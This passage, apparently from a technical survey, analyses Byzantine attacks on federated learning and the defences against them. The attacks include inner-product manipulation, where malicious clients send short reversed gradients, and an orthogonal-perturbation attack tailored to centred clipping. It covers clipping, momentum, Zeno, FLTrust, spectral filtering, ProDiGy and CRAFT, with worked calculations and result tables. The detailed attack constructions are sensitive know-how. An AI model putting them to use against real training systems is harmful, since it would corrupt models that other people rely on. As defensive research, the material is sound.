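When honest clients send momentum vectors, the attacker reverses their mean. The earlier approximation for Krum still applies, with the reduced noise in place of S. For 25 clients, the table gives the noise-to-signal ratio of the original gradients above which Krum selects the reversed vector.

| Byzantine clients f | Scale ε | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
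| 11 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 2.1 | 22 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.37 | 7.0 | 74 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 15 | 154 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.8 | 53 | 560 |

With f = 11 and a noise-to-signal ratio S/‖g‖² of 10, Krum selects the reversed vector if (1 + ε)² is below about 11 times that ratio. Momentum with β = 0.9 lowers the ratio to 0.53 and the limit to 5.8, so the attack still succeeds for any ε below about 1.4. With β = 0.99 the limit is 0.55, and Krum cannot select a reversed vector because (1 + ε)² is always greater than 1.

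This protection weakens as training goes on. If the gradient's length halves while the noise stays the same, S/‖g‖² rises to 40, and an attack with a short reversed vector succeeds again even at β = 0.99.

Momentum also helps the coordinate-wise median. In the earlier case with 12 attackers and gₖ equal to σ, the attacker could make the median negative with 89% probability. At β = 0.9, the spread of the honest values falls to 0.23σ and that probability drops to less than one in 10,000. The median then returns the smallest honest value, which averages about 0.62gₖ and has the correct sign.

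### Why momentum at the server is different

A server can also average over time, by aggregating the clients' latest gradients and keeping a running average of the results. The order of aggregation and time-averaging matters for Krum or a median, but not for a plain average, because then both operations are linear. Krum or a median still receives gradients with the full noise S, so it selects the reversed vector as often as it would without momentum. If Krum outputs −εv̄ in every round, server momentum reduces noise only after aggregation, averaging these vectors into a smoother estimate of −εg.

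### When the path curves

The 1/19 figure assumes a steady gradient. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault warned in their 2020 preprint that momentum can hurt when training follows a strongly curved path, because old gradients then point in other directions and partly cancel the new one. In the extreme case where the gradient reverses every round, momentum with β = 0.9 still reduces the noise variance by a factor of 19, but it reduces the squared signal by a factor of 361, so the ratio of noise variance to squared signal becomes 19 times worse.

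A calculation made for this text covers the cases in between. If the gradient keeps its length and turns by an angle θ each round within one plane, momentum multiplies the noise-to-signal ratio by

(1 − 2β cos θ + β²)/(1 − β²).

This is below 1 only if cos θ is greater than β. Momentum therefore helps if the gradient turns by less than about 26 degrees per round at β = 0.9, or 8 degrees at β = 0.99. A smaller learning rate makes the gradient turn more slowly, so a high β works better with a small learning rate.

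### Tests of momentum with several rules

The largest of these tests is in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021), the conference version of the preprint. It tested two attacks against six defences in 736 configurations, with five random seeds each, for 3,680 runs. The preprint's 440 runs come from a smaller set of experiments.

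In the experiments where an attack lowered the best accuracy reached during training by at least 20%, worker momentum always raised that accuracy, and in more than 60% of these cases it recovered at least 20%. Momentum therefore helped reliably but often did not restore all the lost accuracy. These figures combine both attacks and use the best accuracy of each run, so they do not show momentum's effect on IPM alone or on the final model.

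*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* turned the combination of momentum and robust aggregation into a general recipe called RESAM. The clients send momentum vectors, and the server may use any rule whose output is no further from the honest mean than a fixed multiple of the largest distance between two honest vectors. Momentum shrinks that largest distance, which tightens the bound for every such rule. The experiments covered IPM, ALIE, sign-flipping and label-flipping.

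### Centred clipping

Centred clipping keeps every vector but limits how far each can move the result, whereas Krum discards most vectors and the median discards most values. Karimireddy and colleagues introduced centred clipping together with their analysis of momentum. The server starts from a reference v, usually its output from the previous round, and chooses a radius τ.

1. For each client, it computes the difference mᵢ − v.
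2. If the difference is longer than τ, it shortens it to length τ without changing its direction.
3. It averages the n differences and adds the result to v.

The server can repeat these steps with the new v, but one pass is the default. The computation grows in proportion to n, whereas Krum compares every pair of clients.

In the earlier example, the five values are 0.6, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and −49. With a reference of 1.0 and τ = 2, the honest values' differences from the reference add up to zero. Clipping reduces the attacker's difference from −50 to −2, so the output is 1.0 − 2/5 = 0.6. The attacker cannot move the reference by more than τ/n, however large its value.

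If the attacker sends −0.1 instead, as in IPM with ε = 0.1, the difference is −1.1. This is within the radius, so the server does not clip it, and the output is 0.78, the same as the plain average. With any number of clients, the output equals the plain average when all differences are within τ, because the reference cancels. For f = 11 of 25 clients and ε = 0.1, the output is about 0.52m̄, where m̄ is the mean of the honest momentum vectors. The attack slows training by about half but does not reverse it. The server withstands the attack because it averages the vectors instead of selecting among them. Clipping plays no role here, but it protects the server from long vectors that would defeat a plain average.

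### When the radius is too small

The honest vectors also have to fit within the radius. If they are noisy, they lie far from the reference, while the attackers' short reversed vector lies close to it. A radius between the two distances clips the honest vectors and leaves the reversed one unchanged. Because each output becomes the next reference, the effect builds up.

A rough calculation for this text shows how far it can go. Let a be the fraction of each honest difference that survives clipping, and suppose that the Byzantine vectors pass unclipped. With a steady gradient, the output settles near cg, where

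c = ((n − f)a − fε)/((n − f)a + f).

With no clipping, a = 1 and the formula gives c = 0.52 for 11 attackers and ε = 0.1, the same as the plain average. At a = 0.5, c falls to 0.33, and the direction reverses once a is below about 0.08. If τ is so small that the server clips every vector, each client has equal influence, as in the geometric median. By the earlier approximation, 11 attackers then reverse the output when S/‖g‖² exceeds about 0.70.

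Momentum is also important for clipping because it brings the honest vectors closer to the reference, so a moderate clipping radius leaves most of them unchanged.

### Tests and guarantees for centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues compared centred clipping with Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians in the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier. They used 11 Byzantine clients for IPM but only 5 for ALIE, bit-flipping and label-flipping, so accuracies under different attacks are not directly comparable. Centred clipping did best in almost all settings. With momentum, its accuracy under IPM and ALIE was very close to that of a plain average without attackers.

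The experiment does not test a plain average under IPM, although a plain average would also have kept the correct direction. Another test, without momentum, used radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, and accuracy was very stable across them. At a radius of 1,000 the server probably clips almost nothing, so these results fit the view that averaging provides much of the defence against attacks of moderate length.

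Karimireddy and colleagues' guarantee for clipping holds when at most 10% of clients are Byzantine, which allows two attackers among 25 clients. After repeated clipping, the expected squared error is at most about 4,000(f/n)ρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. With two attackers and independent vectors with noise S, this bound is about 640S. They did not try to optimise the constant. The theorem does not cover the successful test with 11 attackers.

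For momentum they prove a convergence rate that applies to any rule whose expected squared error is at most a constant times (f/n)ρ². Over T rounds, the average of ‖g‖² is at most of the order of

√((S/T)(1/n + f/n)).

This bound goes to zero as T grows, which is impossible without a record of past rounds, by the lower bound for memoryless rules. Attackers still slow training. With 11 attackers among 25 clients, the bracket is 12/25, compared with 1/25 with no attackers, so the server needs about 12 times as many rounds to reach the same bound, ignoring constants. The theorem requires β to approach 1 and the learning rate to fall as T grows, so a fixed β = 0.9 does not give the full guarantee.

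### An attack designed for centred clipping

Özfatura et al. (2022) argue in *Byzantines can also Learn from History* that centred clipping has performed well because the attacks used against it were aimed at the wrong point. IPM and ALIE both start from the current honest mean, while the server clips around its previous output. Clients can work out that output from two successive models and the learning rate. Clipping also depends only on how far an update is from that output, so the attacker can choose the direction freely.

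Their attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP), uses both weaknesses:

1. The attacker forms a target from the server's previous output, with weight 0.9, and the current honest mean, with weight 0.1.
2. It takes a vector of ones and removes the part that lies along the target, which leaves a vector at right angles to it.
3. It scales this vector to length z, adds it to the server's previous output and sends the sum.

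With z = 1 and τ = 1, the Byzantine vector lies on the clipping radius, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The target changes slowly, so the sideways push has nearly the same direction every round and accumulates. Momentum helps the attacker by slowing the target's change further. The attack is also quite effective when the target is only the server's previous output, so the attacker does not need to see any honest vectors.

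ROP adds an almost perpendicular push to the previous output. The resulting vector still points in roughly the right direction, so the attack does not rely on a negative inner product.

The next table compares it with IPM at ε = 0.2 by test accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients that hold similar data. With one IPM attacker, β = 0.9 and τ = 1, centred clipping reached 87.8%.

| f | β | Attack | Clipping, τ = 0.1 | Clipping, τ = 1 | Geometric median | Trimmed mean |
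|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | IPM | 64.9 | 68.3 | 58.6 | 85.0 |
| 5 | 0 | ROP | 20.3 | 22.8 | 37.8 | 60.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 | IPM | 72.0 | 86.3 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| 5 | 0.9 | ROP | 39.8 | 46.2 | 43.3 | 61.9 |
| 5 | 0.99 | IPM | 74.6 | 85.8 | 67.9 | 83.9 |
| 5 | 0.99 | ROP | 64.8 | 48.9 | 52.6 | 65.9 |
| 10 | 0 | IPM | 14.6 | 13.0 | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | ROP | 10.7 | 19.5 | 14.0 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0.9 | IPM | 22.0 | 81.7 | 41.6 | 48.9 |
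| 10 | 0.9 | ROP | 19.9 | 33.5 | 32.7 | 21.1 |
| 10 | 0.99 | IPM | 59.0 | 83.1 | 54.0 | 57.3 |
| 10 | 0.99 | ROP | 37.3 | 32.1 | 40.0 | 40.8 |

The IPM rows support the explanation of the radius given above. With 10 attackers and no momentum, centred clipping collapsed at both radii, although a plain average would have kept the correct sign with a factor of 0.52. With β = 0.9, accuracy recovered to 81.7% at the larger radius but only to 22.0% at the smaller one. The explanation remains untested because Özfatura and colleagues did not report how many honest vectors the server clipped. The results contradict the earlier finding that the radius hardly matters.

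Momentum was less effective when clients' data differed. With 12 attackers, β = 0.99 and τ = 1, accuracy under IPM was 82.4% when the clients' data were similar and 10.1% when they differed. Averaging over time removes the noise from random batches but not the lasting differences between clients. The results for 12 attackers without momentum are identical for both kinds of data. This suggests a copying error, so the table above leaves out that case.

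### Clipping in sequence

To make the reference harder to predict, Özfatura and colleagues propose sequential centred clipping, which processes the clients in small groups. The server sorts the clients by the angle between their vectors and the reference, then splits the sorted list into as many clusters as there are clients in a group (three in their experiments). It forms each group by drawing one client at random from each cluster. It then averages the first group, clips that average around the reference, and uses the result as the reference for the next group.

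This arrangement works well against IPM because the reversed copies form the widest angles with the reference and tend to fall into the same cluster. With 25 clients and five attackers, a group of three would then contain at most one attacker, and its average would be about (2 − ε)/3 times the honest mean. With 11 attackers, the copies also fall into a second cluster, so a group can contain two of them. Its average still points in the right direction if ε is below 0.5.

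In tests with five attackers and β = 0.9, the method nearly matched the accuracy reached without attackers. Özfatura and colleagues advise using it with momentum, because noisy honest vectors can scatter the attackers across clusters and put several in the same group. Their claim of complete robustness against ROP applies to the attack as they designed it, not to a version adapted to the new defence.

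### Attackers who change identity

A client's momentum vector depends on its past gradients, so the guarantee for momentum relies on Karimireddy and colleagues' assumption that the Byzantine set is fixed. They suggest registering participants in advance to prevent attackers from posing as others, but this does not help if an attacker takes over different registered devices at different times. Xie and colleagues, who introduced IPM, allow the Byzantine set to change every round, so the guarantee does not cover their setting.

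*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) shows how momentum fails when the attacker moves between clients. In its example, one of three clients is Byzantine at any time, and the attacker switches clients about every 1/(3(1 − β)) rounds, or every 33 rounds at β = 0.99. A client that becomes honest again still has the attack's bias in its running average, and about half of that bias remains after the 67 rounds before its next turn. All three clients therefore send biased momentum vectors, even though two are always following the protocol, and the server has no honest majority of vectors to rely on. A smaller β would let clients recover faster but would also leave more noise to conceal IPM.

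Filters that keep a record of each client face a similar restriction. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) presents a method that tracks clients over a window of rounds and excludes those whose vectors stray too far. An IPM attacker can avoid exclusion only by keeping ε small enough to stay within the thresholds. The method withstood IPM and ALIE in experiments. Its conditions need to hold only within the current window, so the attacker may switch clients only between windows. Karimireddy and colleagues object that its theory assumes a fixed upper limit on the noise, which excludes even Gaussian noise, and that resetting the list of suspects makes the method sensitive to the length of the window.

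Occasional participation by phones is also a problem for momentum, because a phone's running average from the last time it took part may be based on a model that the server replaced hundreds of rounds ago.

### Variance reduction and double momentum

Variance-reduced momentum corrects old gradients for the model's movement. Each client computes two gradients on the same new batch, one at the current model and one at the previous model, and updates

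mᵢ,ₜ = vᵢ(xₜ) + β(mᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − vᵢ(xₜ₋₁)).

The difference vᵢ(xₜ) − vᵢ(xₜ₋₁) estimates how the gradient changed during the last step. Adding it brings the running average up to date, which addresses the problem of curved paths but requires a second gradient per round. When the gradient is steady, the two terms cancel and the method reduces to ordinary momentum.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with a robust aggregation rule, this makes the bound on the average of ‖g‖² fall as T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). Reducing the bound tenfold then takes about 32 times as many rounds, instead of 100 times as many. Their experiments used ordinary momentum, so they did not test the faster rate.

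Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, apply momentum twice. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients and a second running average of the first, then sends a compressed version of the change. They prove that the second average roughly halves the remaining noise when β is close to 1. At β = 0.9, the noise is about S/38 instead of S/19. In the earlier example with f = 11 and S/‖g‖² = 10, Krum would then select an IPM update only for ε below about 0.7.

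A single average with β of about 0.949 gives the same noise as the two averages together, and the gradients are on average about 18 rounds old in both cases. The second average therefore adds little resistance to IPM that a higher β would not. The paper uses it mainly to reduce compression error as well as gradient noise. The convergence theorem covers any attack, including IPM, but leaves an error proportional to κ and to the differences between clients' data. The variance-reduced version has the same limitation.

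### Robust aggregation with Muon

Before each update, the Muon optimiser orthogonalises the momentum of every weight matrix, which means it decomposes the momentum into separate directions and gives them all equal strength. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026), clients send momentum vectors to the server, which combines them with a robust rule and orthogonalises the result.

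Muon's orthogonalisation discards the length of the update but keeps its sign. If the rule returns 0.52m̄, Muon takes the same step as for m̄, so the slowdown disappears. But if the rule returns −0.1m̄, Muon takes a full step in the wrong direction, ten times as long as the step would be without orthogonalisation. An attacker who gets a reversed vector through the rule can therefore make it short without weakening the attack.

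Malinovsky and colleagues prove convergence up to an error that depends on the differences between clients' data. They tested image models on CIFAR-10 under five attacks and a 38-million-parameter language model under four. Muon did better under attack than the versions of ordinary and normalised gradient descent they tried. These overall comparisons combine several attacks, so they do not show how well Muon resists IPM specifically. By the argument above, that should depend mostly on whether momentum and the aggregation rule keep the sign correct.

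## Defence by checking direction or using trusted data

The cosine of two vectors, their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, depends only on their directions. The cosine of −εv̄ and v̄ is −1 for every ε > 0, so a test of direction can catch a short reversed vector that Krum would select. But the server doesn't know v̄, so it has to compare the clients' vectors with a reference that is also noisy, such as a gradient computed on its own data.

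### How noise blurs the comparison

Two independent honest gradients have an expected inner product of ‖g‖², and each has a squared length of about ‖g‖² + S, so their cosine is about 1/(1 + S/‖g‖²). The mean of 14 honest gradients is less noisy than a single one, so the cosine between the reversed mean and a new honest gradient is larger in absolute value than the cosine between two honest gradients. The table gives approximate values calculated for this text.

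| S/‖g‖² | Two honest gradients | Reversed mean of 14 and a fresh honest gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.68 |
| 10 | 0.09 | −0.23 |
| 100 | 0.01 | −0.03 |

At a ratio of 10, honest vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, and the attack vector is at an angle only slightly greater than 90 degrees to the reference. Honest and attack vectors still have cosines of opposite sign with the reference, and these cosines vary little by chance when the noise is spread over millions of parameters. If the noise lay in only 100 directions, about 18% of honest vectors would fail a sign test against a fresh gradient, while fewer than 1% of reversed vectors would pass it. With an exact reference, the cosines would be 0.30 for honest vectors and −0.76 for the attack vector, so a larger server batch helps by making the reference more accurate. Worker momentum also helps, provided the server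 averages its own gradient in the same way.

### Zeno: measuring the effect on the loss

In each round, a server with its own data can test whether each update lowers the loss. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta proposed this method in *Zeno* (2018), a year before they published IPM.

1. It waits for all n vectors, then draws a few examples from the training distribution. Because it draws them last, attackers cannot tailor their vectors to them.
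2. It gives each vector the score F̂(xₜ) − F̂(xₜ − γv) − w‖v‖², where F̂ is the average loss on these examples and w is a small positive weight.
3. It drops a fixed number of the lowest-scoring vectors, at least f, and averages the rest.

For small steps, the difference in loss is about γ times the inner product of v with the server's gradient. An honest vector lowers the loss by about γ‖g‖² on average, and a reversed one raises it by about γε‖g‖². Zeno doesn't need an honest majority because the server judges each vector using data the server holds, so one honest client is enough in theory.

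The penalty w‖v‖² is meant to limit the damage from long vectors, but it also favours short ones. The experiments in *Zeno* used γ = 0.1 and w = 0.0005. With these values, if we ignore the curvature of the loss, an honest vector's average score turns negative once S/‖g‖² exceeds about 199. A reversed vector with a tiny ε scores almost zero, so it would then rank above the honest one. Curvature can lower this threshold considerably, because a long noisy step may overshoot.

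If the server drops exactly f vectors, the paper's guarantee of progress for small steps holds while ‖g‖² is above 2S/(n − f). With 11 attackers among 25 clients, this threshold is 0.14S, far lower than the 26S derived earlier for Krum. The bound does not depend on how many examples the server draws, and Xie and colleagues conclude that one is enough in theory.

A counterexample worked out for this text shows that this cannot be right. Suppose that 60% of examples have a gradient of +1 and 40% have −1, so g = 0.2. Two honest clients with very large batches send 0.2, a Byzantine client sends −10, which is IPM with ε = 50, and the server drops one vector. In 40% of rounds, the server's single example has a gradient of −1, so −10 scores best and the output is (−10 + 0.2)/2 = −4.9. In the other rounds the output is 0.2, so the average is −1.84. The loss therefore rises on average, even though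 the honest clients' vectors have almost no noise. This happens because the server chooses the vectors using the same example it uses to judge them, which makes the chosen ones look better than they are.

The server's batch must therefore be large enough for its gradient to agree with g. In the experiments, four examples per round were enough for Zeno to match a plain average when there were no attackers. The data must also be representative. If clients hold different data, the analysis assumes that the server can sample from all of it. A coordinator that hands out parts of its own dataset can do this, but federated learning is usually used because the server cannot sample from the clients' data.

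### FLTrust: comparing with a server gradient

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) needs less data. The server collects a small, clean "root dataset", 100 examples by default. In the paper's example, Google does this by asking its employees to type on its phone keyboard. The server trains on this data as a client would, which gives it its own update, v₀. Each round then has three steps.

1. The server computes a trust score for each client, TSᵢ = max(0, cos(vᵢ, v₀)).
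2. It rescales every vector to the length of v₀.
3. It averages the rescaled vectors, weighted by their scores:

R = (1/Σ TSᵢ) · Σ TSᵢ (‖v₀‖/‖vᵢ‖) vᵢ.

The IPM update −εv̄ normally has a negative cosine with v₀, so its score is zero for every ε. At S/‖g‖² = 10, the honest scores are all about 0.09. The formula divides by the sum of the scores, so the output is still roughly the honest mean even though each score is small.

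Setting negative scores to zero is essential. With 11 attackers among 25 clients at the same noise level, the honest clients' scores add up to about 1.3 and the attackers' raw cosines to −2.5, so the total is negative. Multiplying a reversed vector by its negative score turns it forwards again, but dividing by the negative total then reverses the whole output. When Cao and colleagues stopped setting negative scores to zero, on MNIST with moderately skewed data, the error rate was 28% without an attack and at least 90% under every attack they tried.

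Rescaling matters less for short vectors. It stops long vectors from dominating, but it also lengthens short ones. If a reversed vector with ε = 0.1 gets a positive score, rescaling makes it about 25 times as long at this noise level. A variant that only shortens long vectors had an error rate of 6% under each attack, compared with 5% or 6% for the full method.

Cao and colleagues made 20% of the clients malicious and tested label flipping, a backdoor attack and attacks optimised against Krum and the trimmed mean. They did not test IPM, but the optimised attacks also try to move the aggregate opposite to its normal direction. On CIFAR-10, the error rate rose from 18% to at most 20% under FLTrust, but reached 72% under the trimmed mean.

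These results depend on the root dataset, so Cao and colleagues tested the effect of drawing a growing share of that dataset from a single class. With ten classes, a share of 0.1 is representative. The table gives error rates in per cent, including those under an attack designed against FLTrust.

| Share from one class | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
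|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 8 | 18 | 27 |
| 0.6 | 8 | 13 | 21 | 68 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1.0 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

FLTrust tolerates some bias in its root data, but on CIFAR-10 it fails even without an attacker once 80% of that data comes from one class. At 60%, training looks nearly normal unless someone attacks. FLTrust can also exclude honest clients. For example, honest updates from a children's hospital receive zero weight if they oppose the root gradient.

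FLTrust's theoretical guarantee allows any number of malicious clients, but it assumes a strongly convex loss, and its error bound grows with the square root of the ratio of model parameters to root examples. For a million parameters and 100 root examples, that factor is about 189 once the bound's constants are included. Because of these limits, the case for FLTrust rests on its experiments.

### Trusted data used in other ways

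Trusted data do not help much if the server compares distances. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called Balance, which accepts a vector if its distance from v₀ is below a multiple of ‖v₀‖. The multiple shrinks as training goes on. At S/‖g‖² = 10, an honest vector lies about 1.35‖v₀‖ from v₀, whereas the reversed vector −0.1v̄ lies only 1.01‖v₀‖ away. Once the multiple falls below 1.35, the server begins to reject honest vectors while still accepting reversed ones. Krum has the same weakness, although it measures a vector's distance from its neighbours rather than from a trusted reference.

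A server can also correct suspicious updates instead of discarding them. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, pull each vector towards a reference direction r, which their Byzantine-resilient version derives from a root dataset. Their basic formula replaces vᵢ by

(1 − λᵢ)vᵢ + λᵢ(‖vᵢ‖/‖r‖)r, where λᵢ = c(1 − cos(vᵢ, r))

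and c is a setting between 0 and 1. For a reversed vector with a cosine of −0.23, c = 1 gives λᵢ = 1.23, so the first term turns the vector round and the second adds a push along r. At c = 0.5 the result still points slightly the wrong way. By a calculation for this text, c must be above about 0.58 at this noise level. Xiao and colleagues include sign-flipping but not IPM in their list of common attacks.

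### SignGuard: counting signs

SignGuard needs no trusted data. The server discards vectors of unusual length, groups the rest by their proportions of positive, negative and zero entries, and keeps the largest group.

Reversing a vector swaps its shares of positive and negative entries, and the size of ε doesn't affect them. Suppose that 60% of the entries of g are positive, all entries have the same size and S/‖g‖² = 10. Because of noise, a single honest vector has only about 52% positive entries. The mean of 14 vectors has about 58%, so its reversed copy has about 42%. With many parameters, the ten-point difference between the honest vector and the reversed copy is easy to detect. But if half the entries of g are positive and half are negative, both kinds of vector have 50% positive entries, and sign counts can't distinguish them.

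The server must then rely on the length test. At the same noise level, −0.1v̄ is only 4% as long as an honest vector. If the server rejects anything shorter than a tenth of the median length, the attacker can pass by raising ε to slightly more than 0.25. These figures are calculations that assume the attacker does not try to match the honest sign counts.

### Spectral filtering: finding the common direction

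Spectral filters look for a direction in which the received vectors differ unusually strongly. A typical filter does the following.

1. It subtracts the mean of all n vectors from each of them.
2. It finds the direction in which the results vary most.
3. It scores each client by the squared component of its vector along this direction.
4. It drops the f clients with the highest scores and averages the rest.

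Honest noise points in many unrelated directions, while the f copies of −εv̄ are all displaced from the honest mean in one. Under the assumptions of the earlier Krum approximation, the filter finds the attack's direction if

(f(n − f)/n) · (1 + ε)²‖v̄‖² > S, with ‖v̄‖² ≈ ‖g‖² + S/(n − f).

For 25 clients, this gives the noise-to-signal ratios up to which the filter works.

| Scale ε | f = 11 | f = 5 | f = 1 |
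|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | about 1,400 | 16 | 2.4 |
| 1 | always | 80 | 4.6 |
| 10 | always | always | always |

More attackers make the attack easier to detect, because their identical vectors reinforce the same direction. With 11 attackers and ε = 0.1, Krum selects the reversed vector at ratios above 0.11, while the spectral filter detects it up to a ratio of about 16. The honest clients must still be in the majority, because the overall mean lies closer to the larger group, so the filter gives the smaller group higher scores and removes it.

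When the filter misses short copies, the damage is limited because the filter averages the remaining vectors. With five attackers and ε = 0.1, mistakenly dropping five honest vectors scales v̄ by 0.725, which slows training but doesn't reverse it. Differences between clients' data are a more serious problem, because the direction of greatest variation may then separate two kinds of honest client, in which case the filter removes the smaller group.

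The best-known filter of this kind is DnC, short for divide-and-conquer. Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, tested it against IPM with ε = 10 and 9 of 25 clients malicious. On Purchase, a set of shopping records, DnC reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 0.7% for a plain average. They point out that DnC requires the number of attackers, or a good upper limit on it.

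### Looking for copies

Honest clients that train on random batches almost never send identical vectors. In standard IPM, all f Byzantine clients send the same vector, which helps them win Krum's selection. *ProDiGy* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) instead penalises clients for sending identical vectors. It multiplies two scores for each client.

- The proximity score is one divided by a sum of squared distances to other clients' vectors. The sum leaves out the f − 1 nearest vectors, which could be copies, and the f farthest, which could be outliers.
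- The dissimilarity score takes the client's vector and its f − 1 nearest neighbours, and divides their standard deviation by the length of their mean.

The server sets the f lowest products to zero, then averages all vectors, weighting each by its product. For f exact copies, the standard deviation is zero, so the average excludes all of them.

Ergisi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 3 of 10 clients Byzantine. They ran IPM with short vectors (ε up to 0.1) and long ones (ε from 10 to 100), and in each round the attacker chose the scale that moved the output furthest from the honest mean. They strengthened the older rules with nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, including itself, before aggregation. The table gives final accuracy in per cent for one gradient per round without momentum.

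| Rule | Similar data, no attack | Similar data, short IPM | Similar data, long IPM | Skewed data, no attack | Skewed data, short IPM | Skewed data, long IPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 78.3 | 75.1 | 10.0 | 59.3 | 54.1 | 10.0 |
| Mixing and Krum | 78.3 | 72.2 | 77.4 | 59.6 | 16.6 | 57.3 |
| Mixing and median | 78.5 | 72.3 | 77.5 | 60.0 | 23.4 | 57.1 |
| ProDiGy | 78.5 | 77.7 | 77.7 | 58.4 | 55.8 | 57.8 |

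Of these rules, only ProDiGy does well in every column. Its lead over the plain average is small under short IPM, because three attackers among ten can only slow training under plain averaging at these scales. The tests don't include scales between 0.1 and 10.

ProDiGy performed worst against sign-flipping, which produces no copies. With skewed data, momentum and ten local steps, its accuracy fell to 46.7%, while a plain average reached 64.0%. ProDiGy also requires the value of f, and Ergisi and colleagues do not yet have a theoretical guarantee for it.

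An IPM attacker can make its vectors less alike by adding different random noise to each copy. The amount needed depends on ε. At S/‖g‖² = 10, two honest vectors have a cosine of 0.09. By a calculation made for this report, copies of −0.1v̄ are no more alike than that once the noise in each has a squared length of 1.7% of S, because the copies are so short that a little noise greatly changes their direction. At ε = 0.5, the noise would need a squared length of about 43% of S.

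ProDiGy's combined score behaves similarly. With 11 attackers among 25 clients, adding noise of about 2% of S to the copies of −0.1v̄ raises their scores to the level of the honest clients' scores. At ε = 0.3, the noise needed is about a fifth of S. If all 11 copies pass and the weights are about equal, the output reverses only when ε exceeds 0.27, as with Multi-Krum. Penalising similarity therefore makes it harder to reverse the output, but an attacker who only wants to slow training can avoid the penalty with little noise.

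### CRAFT: compression footprints

Many federated systems compress updates to save bandwidth. With lossy compression, the decompressed vector differs slightly from the original. CRAFT, the defence that Shome and Eiers propose, examines how each update changes under this compression.

1. It decompresses the received updates. For every parameter, it subtracts the median across clients and divides by the typical deviation from that median.
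2. It compresses and decompresses each result once more, with a tolerance of 1%, and records five numbers: the relative error, the cosine between input and output, the mean squared error, the change in the share of near-zero entries and the compression ratio. These form the update's footprint.
3. It finds the client whose footprint has a majority of all clients within the smallest radius.
4. It gives each client the weight 1/(1 + (2D)⁴), where D is the distance from that central footprint divided by the radius. The weight is 0.5 at half the radius, 0.06 at the edge and 0.004 at twice the radius.
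5. It takes the weighted median of the decompressed updates for each parameter.

The server computes all footprints itself, so attackers cannot report false ones. It does not need to know f, but it needs an honest majority whose footprints lie close together.

Shome and Eiers tested six attacks on three datasets, with similar data on every client. Final accuracies under IPM, in per cent, were as follows.

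| Rule | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 14.0 | 80.4 | 61.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Krum | 48.0 | 82.6 | 61.0 |
| DnC | 51.3 | 80.3 | 83.2 |
| CRAFT | 54.1 | 82.9 | 81.9 |

CRAFT and DnC do about equally well. The gap on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence of a difference between them, because accuracy averaged only 45.4% to 47.2% over the last 50 rounds in a separate comparison of CRAFT's settings under IPM.

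The choice of ε = 10 also makes this test easier for CRAFT, because such long vectors stand out by their length. Mean squared error, which grows with length, contributed 54% of the separation between honest and malicious footprints under IPM on CIFAR-10.

Short copies might be detectable for a different reason. When 9 of 25 clients are attackers and noise dominates, a very short copy is the median for about 98% of parameters. Subtracting the median then leaves zeros, which compress unusually well. This prediction follows from the method's first step, and small differences between the copies would remove the zeros.

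Shome and Eiers also tested an attacker who knows the defence. In each round, the attacker tries a range of scales, runs each candidate through all of CRAFT and sends the one that moves the output furthest from the honest result. Over 50 rounds on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed close to that under ordinary IPM, and the attackers' combined weight was mostly near zero. On Fashion-MNIST, the accuracy gap was larger and the weight sometimes jumped, but it remained below the attackers' 36% share of the clients. On Purchase, the search made almost no difference.

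This is better evidence than a single fixed scale provides, but Shome and Eiers themselves call the test restricted. The attacker could change only the length of its vector, so it could not choose a new direction or add differences between copies. The people who ran the test had also designed the defence.

In the paper's tests, CRAFT weakened only gradually as the share of attackers grew. Under IPM on CIFAR-10, the attackers' combined weight was 0.03% when they made up 32% of clients and 1.4% when they made up 44%. The second compression raised the server's time per CIFAR-10 round from 0.40 to 1.35 seconds.

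### Adaptive attacks on direction checks

An attacker who expects a direction check can send an update nearly perpendicular to the reference direction, as in the perpendicular attack on centred clipping, but tilted towards it just enough to pass.

A rough calculation for this text shows the effect on FLTrust, again with 11 attackers among 25 clients and S/‖g‖² = 10. Here the attackers know v̄ but not the server's gradient, and all send the same vector at 45 degrees to v̄. Because this vector has less noise than an honest one, its trust score is about 0.16, compared with 0.09 for an honest client. The attackers are 44% of the clients but receive 58% of the weight. The output still has a positive inner product with g, but it also has a component perpendicular to g that is about 1.4 times as long as g and accumulates over rounds if its direction stays the same.

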